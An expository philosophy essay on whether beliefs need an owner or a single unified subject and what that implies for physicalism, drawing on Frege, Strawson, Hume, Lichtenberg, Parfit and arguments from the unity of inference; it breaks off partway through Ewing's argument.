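# Whether Beliefs Need a Single Subject, and What That Means for Physicalism

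## What does it mean to say that a belief has a subject?

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the state someone is in when they take something to be true, and the subject of the belief is whoever or whatever has it. Suppose Ana walks past the grocer's, sees that the lights are off, and comes to believe that the shop is shut. Her neighbour would say, "Ana believes that the shop is shut." A neuroscientist might say, "There is a state in this brain that represents the shop as shut." Both sentences seem to describe the same situation, but only the first mentions Ana.

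Philosophers disagree about how much that omission matters. Some think it matters very little, because once scientists have described the brain state and everything it does, they have described Ana's believing as well, and mentioning her is a convenience. Others think the report leaves out the believer, and that adding further facts about brain states won't fix this. Some of these philosophers conclude that the believer is not a physical thing.

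Philosophers often write reports like the neighbour's in the form "S A that P", where S stands for a subject, A for an attitude and P for a proposition (roughly, what a sentence expresses). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Ahmed hoping that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. A mental state that is about something in this way is called an intentional state, a technical term that has nothing special to do with intending to act. The content of the state is what it represents, which in the neighbour's case is that the shop is shut. If Ben, who lives across the road, believes the same thing, there are two subjects and two states with the same content.

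The report about the brain gives the content of the belief but leaves out the subject and, less obviously, the attitude. A state in Ana's brain might represent the shop as shut because she is imagining that it is shut, or dreading that it is. Representationalists, who think that believing consists in having a suitable mental representation, therefore add that the representation must function as a belief. It must be ready for use in relevant inferences and in deliberation about how to get what one wants. This condition also helps to distinguish beliefs from subpersonal states, which are states of part of a person's brain or cognitive system that carry information but are not something the person believes or feels. The version of the report worth considering is therefore that this brain has a state that represents the shop as shut and functions there as a belief. The dispute is about whether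 this version still leaves anything out.

Even the longer report doesn't easily fit some ordinary beliefs. Ana presumably believes that the shop has fewer than 900 doors, fewer than 901, and so on, and it would be odd if her brain stored a separate representation for each number. Representationalists usually reply that she believes these things implicitly, because she could quickly derive them from something she does store. If so, "a state in this brain" is sometimes shorthand for a set of stored states plus an ability to draw conclusions from them.

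The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* also points out that "belief" can mean a person's state or the content of that state. Contents need no owner. For example, that the Sun circles the Earth could be a belief nobody holds any more. The question about subjects therefore concerns states. Even then, representationalists sometimes use "belief" for the stored representation and sometimes for the state of having it stored. On the second usage a belief has an owner by definition, because having requires a haver, but we can't learn anything about the brain from that definition. The verb "believes" needs a grammatical subject, but this doesn't show that beliefs have owners, since "rains" also needs one and the "it" in "it rains" doesn't refer to anything that does the raining.

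Franz Brentano, the philosopher who brought intentionality into modern discussion in 1874, concluded in a 1911 appendix that when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a person can admire Sherlock Holmes, who doesn't. Brentano's conclusion is a clear statement that thinking needs a subject, though he treats that need as certain there and does not argue for it.

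### Sleeping on it

Ana still believes that the shop is shut on Mondays while she is asleep. This is a standing belief (many authors say "dispositional"). It is true that she believes it in roughly the way it is true that a sleeping runner runs a six-minute mile. When the milk runs out next Monday and it comes to her that the shop is shut, she has an occurrent thought. When she saw the dark window, she had a conscious experience, a state that there is something it is like to be in. Occurrent thoughts are often conscious too, but it is a further question whether they all are, and whether thinking feels like anything in the way that seeing does.

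These differences matter because many arguments about subjects cover only one of the three cases. An argument that starts from the fact that we experience sights and sounds together is about experiences, and it needs another premise to apply to what Ana believes at four in the morning. Arguments about drawing a conclusion mostly concern occurrent thoughts. Showing that a standing belief could exist without a subject, because it is only a readiness to think and act in certain ways, does not show that a pain could.

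A person's occurrent thoughts can also differ from their standing beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. He argues that her occurrent judgement diverges from her dispositional belief, and that her belief state is "in-between". If he is right, there can be a definite answer to who had a thought but none to whether that person believes it.

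### Three claims about subjects

People who say that beliefs need a subject may mean any of the following claims, some of which are much easier to argue for than others.

- Ownership claim: every belief is some subject's belief.
- One-subject claim: thoughts that combine in a single judgement or inference must belong to one and the same subject.
- Simplicity claim: the subject of thought has no parts, and so is neither a brain nor a body.

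Someone can accept the ownership claim and reject the one-subject claim. Suppose surgeons connect Ana's brain to Ben's with a cable. Ana believes that the shop shuts on Mondays. Ben has no belief about that, but he believes that today is Monday. Through the cable, the two beliefs together cause Ben to believe that the shop is shut, though he never acquires Ana's belief about Mondays. Every belief in this story has an owner. A philosopher who calls this an inference will say that its premises had two owners. Defenders of the one-subject claim will answer either that it was only a strange way of causing a belief, not an inference, or that the cable has turned Ana and Ben into one thinker.

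One can just as easily accept the one-subject claim and reject the simplicity claim. The two wheels on which someone cycles home must belong to one bicycle, but a bicycle has many parts. Similarly, Ana's two premises may have to belong to one Ana, even though Ana is an animal with a liver and billions of neurons. Showing that the subject has no parts takes a further argument. René Descartes thought introspection supplied it, because when he considered himself as a thinking thing, he could distinguish no parts. He added that anything material has parts, and inferred that the mind is not material. Immanuel Kant rejected this argument but still gave the unity of consciousness a central place in his own philosophy, which is some evidence that philosophers can in practice hold the one-subject claim without the simplicity claim.

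The reverse entailments fail too. If the subject of thought has no parts, it doesn't follow that every belief has a subject. The one-subject claim implies that thoughts have an owner when they combine, but it leaves open whether a belief that never combines with anything has one.

One could also doubt that a subject is a separate thing in the world. David Hume described the mind as a bundle of perceptions, though he later admitted in an appendix that he could not make his account consistent. In the late twentieth century, the British philosopher Derek Parfit defended a descendant of this view called reductionism about persons, on which a person's existence consists in a body and a series of interrelated mental events, with no separate self. A reductionist can still say that Ana has beliefs, and can even accept the ownership claim, but denies that "Ana" names something over and above the body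 and the events.

### What the claims threaten

Physicalism, which many authors call materialism, is the view that everything about the mind is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. The American philosopher David Lewis explained "fixed by" with the example of a dot-matrix picture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) repeats. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures can't differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Likewise, a physicalist will say, a world physically identical to ours couldn't differ from it in whether Ana thinks the shop is open. Most philosophers now concede that this condition alone is too weak to define physicalism, because a dualist could accept it by holding that mental facts are quite different from physical facts but necessarily follow from them.

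Reductive physicalists go further, holding that mental states are identical with physical states or that physical states fully explain them. Type physicalists identify kinds of mental state with kinds of physical state. On their view, believing that the shop is shut is the same property as some physical property, so Ana and Ben must be physically alike in that respect if they share the belief. Token physicalists identify only particular states. Ana's believing it this Monday is some particular state of her brain, and Ben's is some particular state of his, but the two may have nothing physical in common. This fits better with the widespread idea that physically very different creatures could share a belief. But token physicalism is also a weaker claim, since it allows that Ana's brain state has mental properties wholly distinct from its physical ones.

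No physical object seems to *be* the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, yet the court's existence is no threat to physicalism, because the physical facts could still fix every fact about it. Similarly, physicalism may survive if someone shows that Ana is not identical with her brain or her body, because she may be related to her body somewhat as the court is to its judges and buildings. The simplicity claim is meant to rule out this possibility too, since it holds that a believer, unlike a court, has no parts.

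Many physicalists are functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Ana's state counts as the belief that the shop is shut because things like dark windows tend to cause it, and because, together with a wish for milk, it tends to send her to a different shop. What the state is made of doesn't matter, so a Martian could have the same belief without having neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) says that what matters is the state's role "in the system of which it is a part". The system is important because Ana's belief and Ben's wish for milk would not together send either of them to a different shop.

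### Kinds of mental unity

When philosophers say that thoughts must come together in one mind, "together" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised April 2025) lists ten kinds of unity, four of which matter for beliefs. Its running example is Mary, who sits in her car at a red light, watching protesters cross while "Goodnight Irene" plays on the radio.

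Two states have subject unity when they belong to the same subject, as Mary's seeing protesters and hearing a song both belong to Mary. They have access unity when the same systems can use their contents, so Mary can report what she sees and what she hears, or reason from both. They have representational unity when their contents are integrated, so that Mary can report the protesters and the song together without reporting each and then inferring the pair. They have phenomenal unity when there is something it is like for her to be in both at once.

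Only phenomenal unity requires consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the other three notions of unity would still apply to a "zombie" Mary, a duplicate with no conscious experience, although they lose some of their philosophical interest when nothing connects them to experience (a judgement the entry does not fully defend). Standing beliefs are a more ordinary example. While Ana sleeps, her belief that the shop shuts on Mondays and her belief that tomorrow is Monday both belong to her, and both are available for the same planning in the morning. She may even have a single belief that integrates them, that the shop will be shut tomorrow, though there is nothing it is like for her to have any of these beliefs.

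Subject unity does not guarantee access unity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a family of theories on which one person's beliefs are divided into separate fragments, so that a change to one belief need not affect others, even logically related ones. If these theories are right, Ana could be the subject of both beliefs about Monday and still set out for the shop with her bag.

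Stated more precisely, the one-subject claim is that if thoughts combine in one inference, they have one subject. It is easy to confuse with a thesis about the experiences of a single subject. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, begin from the fact that a subject has many distinct experiences at any moment, such as seeing a red book and hearing birds. The thesis associated with them is that, necessarily, all the experiences a subject has at a time are phenomenally unified. A single person with two separate streams of experience would refute this thesis but would not affect the one-subject claim.

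Both theses depend on what counts as a subject. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) argues that the unity thesis is unacceptably vague until someone defines "subject", and that every plausible definition makes it trivially true. The one-subject claim runs the same risk. If "subject" just means "whatever has all the thoughts that go into an inference", the claim is trivially true and doesn't help us decide whether Ana is a brain. Bayne proposes that a subject is an animal of some sort. On that definition, the one-subject claim could be false, and if the cable between Ana and Ben really carried an inference, that would be a counterexample.

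## Could there be a belief that belongs to nobody?

In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918), the German logician Gottlob Frege described a walk past a green meadow. The meadow and its frogs exist whether or not he looks at them, but his impression of green exists only because he has it. Frege called such impressions "ideas", along with sensations, moods and wishes. He held that every idea needs a bearer, someone to whose consciousness it belongs. It seemed absurd to him that a pain or a wish could exist without one.

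Frege also held that each idea has only one bearer. A friend can see the strawberry Frege is holding but can't have his impression of it, and someone who pities Frege feels pity, not Frege's pain. Frege reasoned that if two people had a single idea, it would exist independently of each of them. But an idea with two bearers might still need at least one, just as a wall shared by two houses can survive the loss of either house but perhaps not both. Frege wondered whether his ideas could also belong to a larger, divine consciousness of which he was a part, but he put the question aside as beyond human knowledge.

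Frege thought that the contents of beliefs, unlike ideas, can be shared. Ana and Ben can both accept Pythagoras's theorem. If the theorem were an idea, each of them would have a separate one, and they could no longer contradict each other about it. They would be like two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket, and people could not share a science. Frege concluded that the thoughts we grasp belong to a "third realm". We can't perceive them with the senses, just as we can't perceive ideas, but they need no bearer, like physical things such as meadows.

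So the content that the shop is shut doesn't need Ana. Frege's essay is less clear about her believing it. His list of ideas doesn't mention beliefs. He described judging as recognising that a thought is true, which sounds like something only somebody could do, but this is not yet an argument. His claims about ideas don't carry over easily to beliefs either, because they depend on ideas being contents of someone's consciousness. It is hard to make sense of a pain that nobody feels, but Ana's belief about Mondays continues through the night while nobody, including Ana, is aware of it.

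Needing a bearer is a stronger condition than having an owner. Rory Madden, in *Personal Identity and the Self* (2024), explains the difference with the Cheshire Cat, which vanishes and leaves its grin behind. This is absurd because a grin, by its nature, is something that something grins. Likewise, a dent must be a dent in some surface. A state has a bearer in this sense if its nature includes standing in a certain relation to that particular thing, so that the state couldn't exist without it.

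Much of what we call belonging is looser than this. A sock belongs to Ana's laundry pile, but it could have been in Ben's, or in no pile at all. Perhaps beliefs belong to believers only in this way, because they occur in a certain body or connect with certain other beliefs. In that case, even if every belief so far has had an owner, there could be one that belonged to nobody.

### Strawson's objection to theories without owners

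The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought the concept of a person was one of our most basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains that, in his view, our right to use such concepts does not depend on reducing them to experience. In *Individuals* (1959), he tried to show that people who deny that experiences have owners, a view he called the no-ownership theory, must rely on owners to state it. Madden finds this theory in Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle.

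According to this theory, one body has a special place among the causes of a person's experiences. Ana sees only when a particular pair of eyes is open, and she feels pain when a particular hand touches the stove. Since no other body plays this part, she comes to think that something owns her experiences and that they could not have been anyone else's. The no-ownership theorist says that this is an illusion, and that there is only the causal connection, which could have been different. Strawson agreed that the connection could have been different. He imagined someone whose sight depends on three bodies. This person sees only when the first body's eyes are open, sees from wherever the second body is, and sees in whatever direction the third is facing.

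His objection was that the theorist can't say what the causal connection connects. "All experiences depend on this body" is false, because Ben's don't. "All Ana's experiences depend on this body" is better, but it contains the possessive that the theorist set out to explain away. If the theorist replies that "Ana's experiences" simply means "the experiences that depend on this body", the claim becomes "All the experiences that depend on this body depend on this body". That is true whatever the facts are, so it doesn't describe the contingent connection that was supposed to produce the illusion.

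In *Strawson on Persons (1959)*, Steve Bayne (2001; not the Bayne of Bayne and Chalmers) treats this passage as the crucial one but complains that Strawson considers too few alternatives. Even people who believe in a "pure ego", a subject distinct from the body, needn't think that every mental event must have an owner. C. D. Broad described a version of that theory on which there could be mental events that no ego owns.

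Eddy Zemach, in *Strawson's transcendental deduction*, objects that Strawson confused two kinds of necessity. It is necessary that all husbands are married, but it doesn't follow that any particular husband had to marry. Similarly, nothing counts as Ana's experience unless Ana has it, but it doesn't follow that the experience had to be hers, or anyone's at all. This answers the suggestion that "my" implies an essential owner, but leaves open what else the no-ownership theorist could mean by "my".

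Madden offers the theorist a simpler way out. Ana can pick out her present experiences from the inside as "these" and say that they depend on this body. She mentions no owner, and she allows that other experiences may depend on other bodies. A follower of Strawson will ask who is picking out the experiences. Madden answers for the theorist that picking them out only requires one experience in a connected group to register others in the group.

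A harder case is one in which a burn on one body's hand causes pain while another body's open eyes produce a view of the sea. There might be one person here with two bodies, who is in pain and sees the sea, or two people, one in pain and the other seeing the sea. These seem to be different situations, but the experiences depend on the two bodies in the same way in both. Having an experience must therefore involve more than its depending on a body, as Strawson rightly insisted against Schlick. But it needn't involve a bearer. The no-ownership theorist can say that in the first situation the pain and the view belong to one bundle of experiences that act directly on one another, and in the second they belong to two bundles.

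Strawson's argument therefore refutes a theory that explains ownership by causal dependence on a body, but not a theory that adds bundles. It also concerns experiences, and Madden's defence covers only conscious sensory experience. He allows that dispositions such as a gloomy manner or gymnastic ability may have bearers. If Ana's standing belief is a readiness to think and act in certain ways, then something has to be ready, just as there can't be fragility without something fragile. So it is easier to argue that a belief needs a bearer than that a pain does. But for all this argument shows, the thing that is ready might be a brain.

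Strawson thought the owners of conscious states were persons, not egos. A person, for him, is a single thing that can be both six feet tall and angry, and we couldn't ascribe anger to anything unless we ascribed it to the same things that have heights. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out his argument against Descartes. If Ana can ascribe states of consciousness to herself, she can ascribe them to others. To do that she must be able to identify the others, and she couldn't identify Ben if he were a pure ego with no body to find him by. So Ben is not a pure ego. Whether or not the first step is right, Strawson is using the same theory to defend the ownership claim and attack the simplicity claim.

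### What makes a belief the belief it is

Ana and Ben both believe that the shop is shut, and their beliefs may have begun at the same moment. One natural explanation of why there are two beliefs is that one is hers and the other is his. Strawson generalised this explanation. He wrote that experiences "owe their identity as particulars to the identity of the person" who has them, and inferred that it is logically impossible for one person's experience to have been someone else's. Parfit (1999) discusses the passage at length in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*.

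The British metaphysician E. J. Lowe used this idea to argue against attempts to construct a person out of mental states, notably in *Subjects of Experience* (1996). Such accounts have to identify a person by identifying the states that make that person up. But if a state's identity depends partly on whose it is, we can't identify the states without already identifying the person. Bricks don't raise this problem, because we can identify them before there is a house.

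One reply to Strawson and Lowe is that we can pick out a mental state without mentioning a person. A. J. Ayer said that we could identify an experience as the one that depends causally on a certain body. Parfit suggests identifying it by the brain event in which it occurs. But we may be able to pick something out by a feature that doesn't make it the thing it is, as we can pick out a man by his hat. Strawson and Lowe were making a claim about identity, so the reply has to show that something other than the subject could make a state the state it is.

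Christopher Peacocke, another British philosopher, has an argument for this. Surgeons have treated some epileptic patients by cutting the connection between the halves of the brain, and there is evidence that each half then has its own stream of experience. Such a patient might have two exactly similar experiences at the same time, one in each stream. These would have the same owner, quality and time, so something else must make them two. John McDowell answered that the patient contains two smaller subjects, one per stream, and that each experience gets its identity from its subject. Peacocke and Parfit think this gets the order wrong, since nobody counts the smaller subjects first and then infers that there are two streams. Parfit adds that we can just as well describe the patient as one person with two streams.

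Parfit argues from an imagined case in which surgeons divide his brain and, in Hospital A, put one half into a new body. The patient wakes up with Parfit's memories and character. In one version, the staff at Hospital B destroy the other half. In another, they successfully transplant it into a second body. Most criteria of personal identity imply that Parfit survives in the first version, since he could live with half a brain and could survive a brain transplant. In the second version, two people wake up. He can't be both of them, and it isn't plausible that he is only one, so on these criteria he is neither, and the patient in A is somebody new. But everything that happens in Hospital A is intrinsically the same in both versions. Parfit concludes that the patient in A would have the very same experiences in both, and that they would be Parfit's in the first and someone else's in the second.

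Someone who agrees with Strawson can reply that the patients' experiences must be different because the patients are different people. But then which experiences are now occurring in Hospital A depends on what the staff did in Hospital B, although nothing that happened in B affected A. Parfit finds this hard to believe, and it does look like a serious drawback. It isn't a contradiction, though, and he admits that people who agree with Strawson would be willing to reject one of Parfit's premises.

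Parfit then offers a way to avoid the dispute. When a racehorse wins the Derby, we can count the victory as the horse's or as its owner's. If you had bought the Queen's horse just before the race, the same horse would have won in the same way, but the Queen's victory would not have occurred, because the victory would have been yours. Both ways of counting make sense. He thinks reductionists can grant that we ordinarily count experiences by their owners, as long as there is another way to count them that doesn't use owners.

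This reply works less well for beliefs than for the sights and pains that Parfit had in mind. We mostly count beliefs by believer and content. If Ana's brain stored the information about Mondays in two places, we would still say she had one belief. Her belief that the shop has fewer than 901 doors may not be stored separately anywhere in her brain. In both cases, our ordinary way of counting beliefs fits Strawson's view.

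Picking out beliefs by their causes and effects has a related difficulty. We can describe Ana's belief as the one that the dark window caused and that will send her to a different shop. But it will send her there only if combined with a wish for milk, and Ben's wish won't do. The wish and the belief have to be in the same thing. A reductionist will say this thing is a brain or a living body, and we can tell two brains apart without knowing anything about believers. So we can count beliefs without using the concept of a subject, provided we already have brains or bodies to group them by. It doesn't follow that a belief could occur without a subject, because a brain with beliefs in it may well be enough for there to be a believer.

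### Hume's bundle and Lichtenberg's "it thinks"

David Hume would have rejected Frege's remark about pains. He thought that each perception could exist separately and needed nothing to support it. On this view, the ache in someone's toe might have been the only thing in the universe, an implication that Harold Noonan, who writes on personal identity, calls absurd. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid protested, "I am not thought, I am not action, I am not feeling". He said he was something that thinks, acts and suffers.

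Sydney Shoemaker, in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Identity* (1963), doubted that the two sides had a definite disagreement. If a subject is just something that thinks and has experiences, anyone who admits that people think has admitted that people are subjects. Shoemaker looked for a richer meaning and found very little. Bertrand Russell defined a subject as any entity that is acquainted with something. Broad said that a pure ego owns events without being an event, and explained this ownership only as a peculiar asymmetric relation. John Locke supposed that a single person might continue while a series of immaterial substances did the thinking, but he also defined a person as a thinking being, so it is hard to see what role the substances played.

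Hume's main evidence was that he looked into himself and found only perceptions. Madden gives a modern version. Sitting back with his eyes closed, he notices a hum of bodily sensation, drifting afterimages, an engine in the distance and the stale taste of coffee, but nothing that seems to be their bearer. G. E. Moore had already pointed out a possible mistake in this reasoning when he said that Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his lectures of the 1930s, failed to distinguish "what I see" from "my seeing of it". The taste of coffee is something that a person tastes, and we shouldn't expect to find the taster among the flavours. The point is especially clear with belief. If someone asks Ana to attend to her belief that the shop is shut, she will think about the shop. She won't find a believer there, but she won't find a *believing* either, and no one infers from this that she has no belief.

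Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and aphorist, gave those who deny that thoughts need owners a better argument than introspection. He thought that Descartes had already gone too far in saying "I think", and that we should say "it thinks", as we say "it is lightning", where "it" doesn't refer to anything that flashes. Madden notes that one can accept this comparison without accepting Hume's view that a perception could exist on its own. Lightning can occur only where there are charged particles and a difference in electrical potential, but the flash doesn't belong to any particular object as a grin belongs to a cat. Similarly, thinking might require a working brain, or something like one, without being essentially the thinking of any particular thing.

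Lichtenberg's comparison also shows how a report of the form "S A that P" could mislead. The fact that Berlin is stormy requires Berlin, but the flashes that make it stormy just happen to occur there. Madden suggests that a no-bearer theorist can treat experiences in the same way. The fact that Ana believes that the shop is shut requires Ana, but it doesn't follow that the state in virtue of which she believes it requires her too. The ownership claim is trivial if it is about the fact, so the dispute has to be about the state.

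Some philosophers reply that every event is a change in some thing, so a thought must be a change in a thinker. P. F. Strawson gave counterexamples to the principle, since a flash or a bang can occur without anything that flashes or bangs. Parfit adds that even if the principle were true, it wouldn't show that thoughts have thinkers. A physicalist can satisfy it by saying that each thought is a change in a brain, without saying that the brain thinks it. Dualists can't easily use the principle to establish individual thinkers either. They would need a non-physical thing for thoughts to happen to, but Thomas Nagel has suggested that this might be a single medium underlying every mind, which wouldn't be an individual subject.

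Lichtenberg's view faces a different objection when applied to beliefs. It seems just possible to imagine a single pain in an otherwise empty world, but it is much harder to imagine a single belief that the shop is shut, with no other beliefs about shops, doors or anything else. Shoemaker has argued that a thought can occur only in the context of many others. Parfit replies by imagining an artificial replica of himself that wakes up, has one thought and then dies. The replica's thought could have the same content as one of Parfit's, because its brain is an exact copy of his. If this is right, the thoughts that supply the context needn't all belong to the thinker. But the replica is itself a thinker, so this is not an example of a thought without a thinker.

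### Parfit's beings who have no word for "I"

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit said that we could describe the whole of reality impersonally, without claiming that persons exist. His critics thought that this put him close to Hume. Shoemaker complained that Parfit treated experiences like bricks, which merely happen to make up a building, when experiences by their nature require subjects. McDowell doubted that thinking could be "a subjectless occurrence", something that merely happens, as bad weather does. He also argued that a reductionist account of persons explains nothing unless one could understand it before having the concept of a person.

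In 1999 Parfit answered by imagining beings who live as we do but lack the concept of a subject. They know about their bodies, and they know that thoughts, experiences and acts occur in unified sequences, each closely related to one body. They don't think of anything as *having* the experiences or *doing* the acts. They name the sequences, so where we say that Tenzing climbed Everest, they say that in Tenzing there was a climbing of Everest. Instead of "I saw the Great Fire", one of them says, "This included a seeing of the fire." One who is angry says, "Anger has arisen here." A mountaineer wonders, "Should this include a crossing of that ridge of ice?"

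Ana's counterpart would presumably say, "This includes a belief that the shop is shut on Mondays." The wording is strange, but it would serve her well enough when she was deciding when to buy milk.

Parfit claims that this scheme is coherent and "metaphysically no worse than ours". If so, these beings could understand what experiences are and how they form a single mental life, and we could then teach them the concept of a person, which McDowell thought impossible. The mountaineer's decision is an awkward case, because most of us find it hard to regard our own decisions as things that merely happen. Parfit thinks this may be an illusion of perspective, since we easily regard other people's decisions, and our own past ones, as events. This may be too quick. He mentions the objection that his view leaves out agency but doesn't try to answer it fully.

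A more technical objection comes from Kant, by way of Strawson and Shoemaker. To know about a world that exists independently of us, we have to rely on memories of past observations, and for that we need some idea of where the observations were made, which can't have been just anywhere. The British philosopher Quassim Cassam concludes that anyone with such knowledge must be able to ascribe the observations to himself and grasp his own identity through time. Parfit grants that the observations must come from a restricted set of places, such as the path of one body. But he replies that the beings he imagines can know that the observations in this sequence all came from the path of this body without the further thought that somebody made them.

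McDowell was unmoved, and asked why the story didn't simply describe creatures who are "egregiously wrong about" their subject matter, since they fail to realise that experiences are episodes in the lives of subjects. Parfit answers by comparing his beings to people who have the concept of a continuous flowing of water in a certain pattern but not the concept of a river. These people would miss the truth that their country contains many rivers, but they would have no false beliefs about the water, and one could hardly say that they misunderstood it. Parfit's beings also miss some truths without believing anything false. They never deny that experiences have subjects, because they can't formulate the question.

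The reply is strongest if a person is related to her mental life as a river is to its water. Reductionists believe roughly this and their opponents deny it, so the reply probably won't change anyone's mind. But it does show that a reductionist's account needn't be circular.

### Cassam's objection and Parfit's retraction

Cassam also persuaded Parfit to give up his claim that a complete description of our world could be impersonal. Suppose that Ana thinks, "I must go to the other shop." Being about Ana is part of what makes this the thought it is, and distinguishes it from Ben's thought in the same words. A complete description of her thoughts must therefore say that some of them are about her, and so must mention a person. The same is true of a complete description of our world, because our world contains people who think about themselves.

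Parfit accepts this, and writes that his claim that an impersonal description could be complete was a mistake. He denies that this refutes reductionism, because the same holds for things that no one regards as mysterious. To describe the thought "That is my audio system", one has to say which audio system it is about, but audio systems still consist of components. Cassam's objection also doesn't apply to the imagined beings, since they have no thoughts about persons. Faced with a brain transplant, they can ask whether this brain will continue to exist and whether this sequence of experiences will go on, but they can't ask, "Will the person who wakes up be me?" Parfit regards this as an advantage, because he thinks that the question may have no answer and that we find this very hard to accept.

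### Two kinds of dependence

Shoemaker's complaint about bricks raises the question of how something could be made of parts that exist only because they belong to it. Parfit begins by distinguishing compositional dependence from adjectival dependence. A tree depends compositionally on its cells because they make it up. A dent depends adjectivally on the surface it is in, although the surface is not one of its parts. Reductionists think that persons depend compositionally on bodies and mental events. Shoemaker thinks that experiences depend adjectivally on persons, as a dent depends on a surface or the bending of a branch depends on the branch.

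It seems that experiences can't both depend on a person and help to constitute that person, because each claim treats a different thing as more basic. Parfit replies that dependence can run in both directions. He suggests three conditions for one thing to depend adjectivally on another, and a move in chess satisfies all three with respect to its game. It is essentially a move in a game, it couldn't occur outside one, and it couldn't have been a move in a different game. Yet the moves together constitute the game. Similarly, the trunk and branches of a tree couldn't have been, at least originally, those of a different tree. So experiences could depend adjectivally on the person they help to constitute.

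Parfit's analogies don't fully match the case of persons. Dents are states of a surface, which persists through time, but moves aren't states of a game and branches aren't states of a tree. Parfit notices this and adds the example of a football team's victory, which must be some team's victory and happens to something that lasts. But a victory doesn't obviously help make up the team that wins it. So some of his examples help make up what they depend on, and others happen to something that persists, but apart from persons he has no clear example that does both. This doesn't make his view incoherent, but it makes persons a more unusual case than his analogies suggest.

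Chess and trees also help with Lowe's circle. We can tell which game a move belongs to by who was playing, where and when, and which tree a trunk belongs to by where it grew. A whole and its parts can depend on each other as long as we can identify the whole by something outside the circle. For a person, that can be a brain or a living body. Lowe's argument is therefore much more damaging to someone like Hume, who wanted to build the self from perceptions alone, than to a reductionist who starts with a body and its mental events.

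### The ownership claim that reductionists accept

Near the end of the paper, Parfit writes that it is true that "all thoughts have thinkers, and that all experiences have subjects". He compares this to the truth that wherever water flows continuously in a certain pattern, there is a river that does the flowing. His argument requires only that someone could coherently think about experiences without thinking that they have subjects, not that someone could coherently think that some experiences have no subject. The imagined beings are themselves subjects, and when they learn our concept of a person, they will find out that they are persons.

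Parfit is less certain why thoughts must have thinkers. He had assumed that this follows from our concepts, so that Descartes could infer from "This is the thinking of a thought" that there was a thinker, and that he was it, without learning anything more about reality. In 1999 he allows that this may have been wrong in either of two ways. Our concept of a thinker might require more than the occurrence of a thought, in which case a thought could occur without anyone thinking it. Or there might be a deeper reason why thoughts need thinkers. Shoemaker proposes that a state counts as a thought only through its role in a larger system of states, and that such a system constitutes a thinker. Parfit says that if this argument is sound, the truth that thoughts have thinkers has significant consequences for what exists.

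He also describes a world in which having a subject would mean very little. Its inhabitants divide and fuse so often and so irregularly that their memories and observations form a tangled network. Every thought there could still be assigned a subject, either by giving each momentary state of consciousness its own brief subject or by assigning all of them to a single World Soul. Neither assignment would be useful or explain anything, and any other way of dividing the states among subjects would be arbitrary.

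People on most sides of the dispute can accept the weak claim that wherever there is a belief, something has it. The believer might be a soul, an animal, a brain, or a person who consists in a body and a series of mental events. Galen Strawson holds that every experience has a subject, but that such subjects may be very short-lived. A physicalist can accept the weak claim without giving anything up. When Sperry, the neuroscientist who studied the split-brain patients, wrote that one hemisphere "sees" a message, a colleague objected that hemispheres don't see. Sperry then wrote that a seeing was occurring *in* the hemisphere. Parfit doubts that the change from "had by" to "occurring in" was important. If he is right, the neuroscientist who reports a state in Ana's brain, and says enough about the rest of her brain and body, has described what makes it true that she believes something, even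 if the report leaves out the word "Ana".

The strong ownership claim is that a belief depends on a subject which is not itself made up, even in part, of beliefs and other mental states. Descartes accepted it, and Lowe's argument was meant to support it. Shoemaker agrees that experiences by their nature need subjects, but he rejects the strong claim because he thinks a subject is constituted by a system of states and a body. So insisting that ownership is essential isn't enough to get from the weak claim to the strong one. To defend the strong claim, one has to show that a body and its states would not constitute a believer, however they were organised.

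## Must the steps of one inference belong to one thinker?

The arguments about ownership consider beliefs one at a time, but reasoning combines several, and some philosophers think this requires a subject. Victor Reppert, a philosopher who writes against naturalism (roughly, the view that there is nothing beyond the natural world), gives an example in his blog post *unity of consciousness* (2005). Dennis thinks that all men are mortal, Bill thinks that Socrates is a man, and Reppert thinks that Socrates is mortal. Between them they have every step of a valid argument, but nobody has inferred anything. Reppert argues that in a rational inference the same entity must think the premises and the conclusion. He adds that writers who regard the unified self as an illusion, such as Susan Blackmore and Steven Pinker, should apparently regard inference as an illusion too.

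Almost everyone will agree that nobody in the example has inferred anything. The three thoughts belong to different people and have no effect on one another. Either fact could explain why there is no inference, so we need cases where only one of them holds.

An inference takes more than a single thinker, because the thoughts also have to be connected. Eric Marcus's *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness* has two examples. In the first, someone asks Marcus whether he has ever been to a landlocked country. He thinks for a few moments and says no, although he believes that he has been to Switzerland and that Switzerland is landlocked. In the second, Bob is fishing a bit of eggshell out of a bowl of yolks when his boss phones to send him to Duluth that afternoon. Bob is so angry that he goes on chasing the eggshell for a full minute before he realises that he won't be making the frittata.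 In both cases one person has all the premises but hasn't drawn the conclusion. The harder case is the reverse, in which the thoughts belong to different people but affect one another as a single person's thoughts do.

### Wolves, lambs and "I think"

The philosopher A. C. Ewing argued for a single thinker in more detail, in a passage that the philosopher J. P. Moreland quotes in *J. P. Moreland and A. C. Ewing on the Argument from Reason*. Ewing argued that if one being thought of wolves, another of eating and another of lambs, nobody would have thought that wolves eat lambs, so one being must be aware of all the constituents of a proposition to understand it. Similarly, one being must entertain both the premises and the conclusion of an argument to see that it is valid, and must be aware of two things at once, "at least in memory", to compare them. Because these acts take time, Ewing concluded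 that literally the same entity must exist continuously from the beginning to the end of each.

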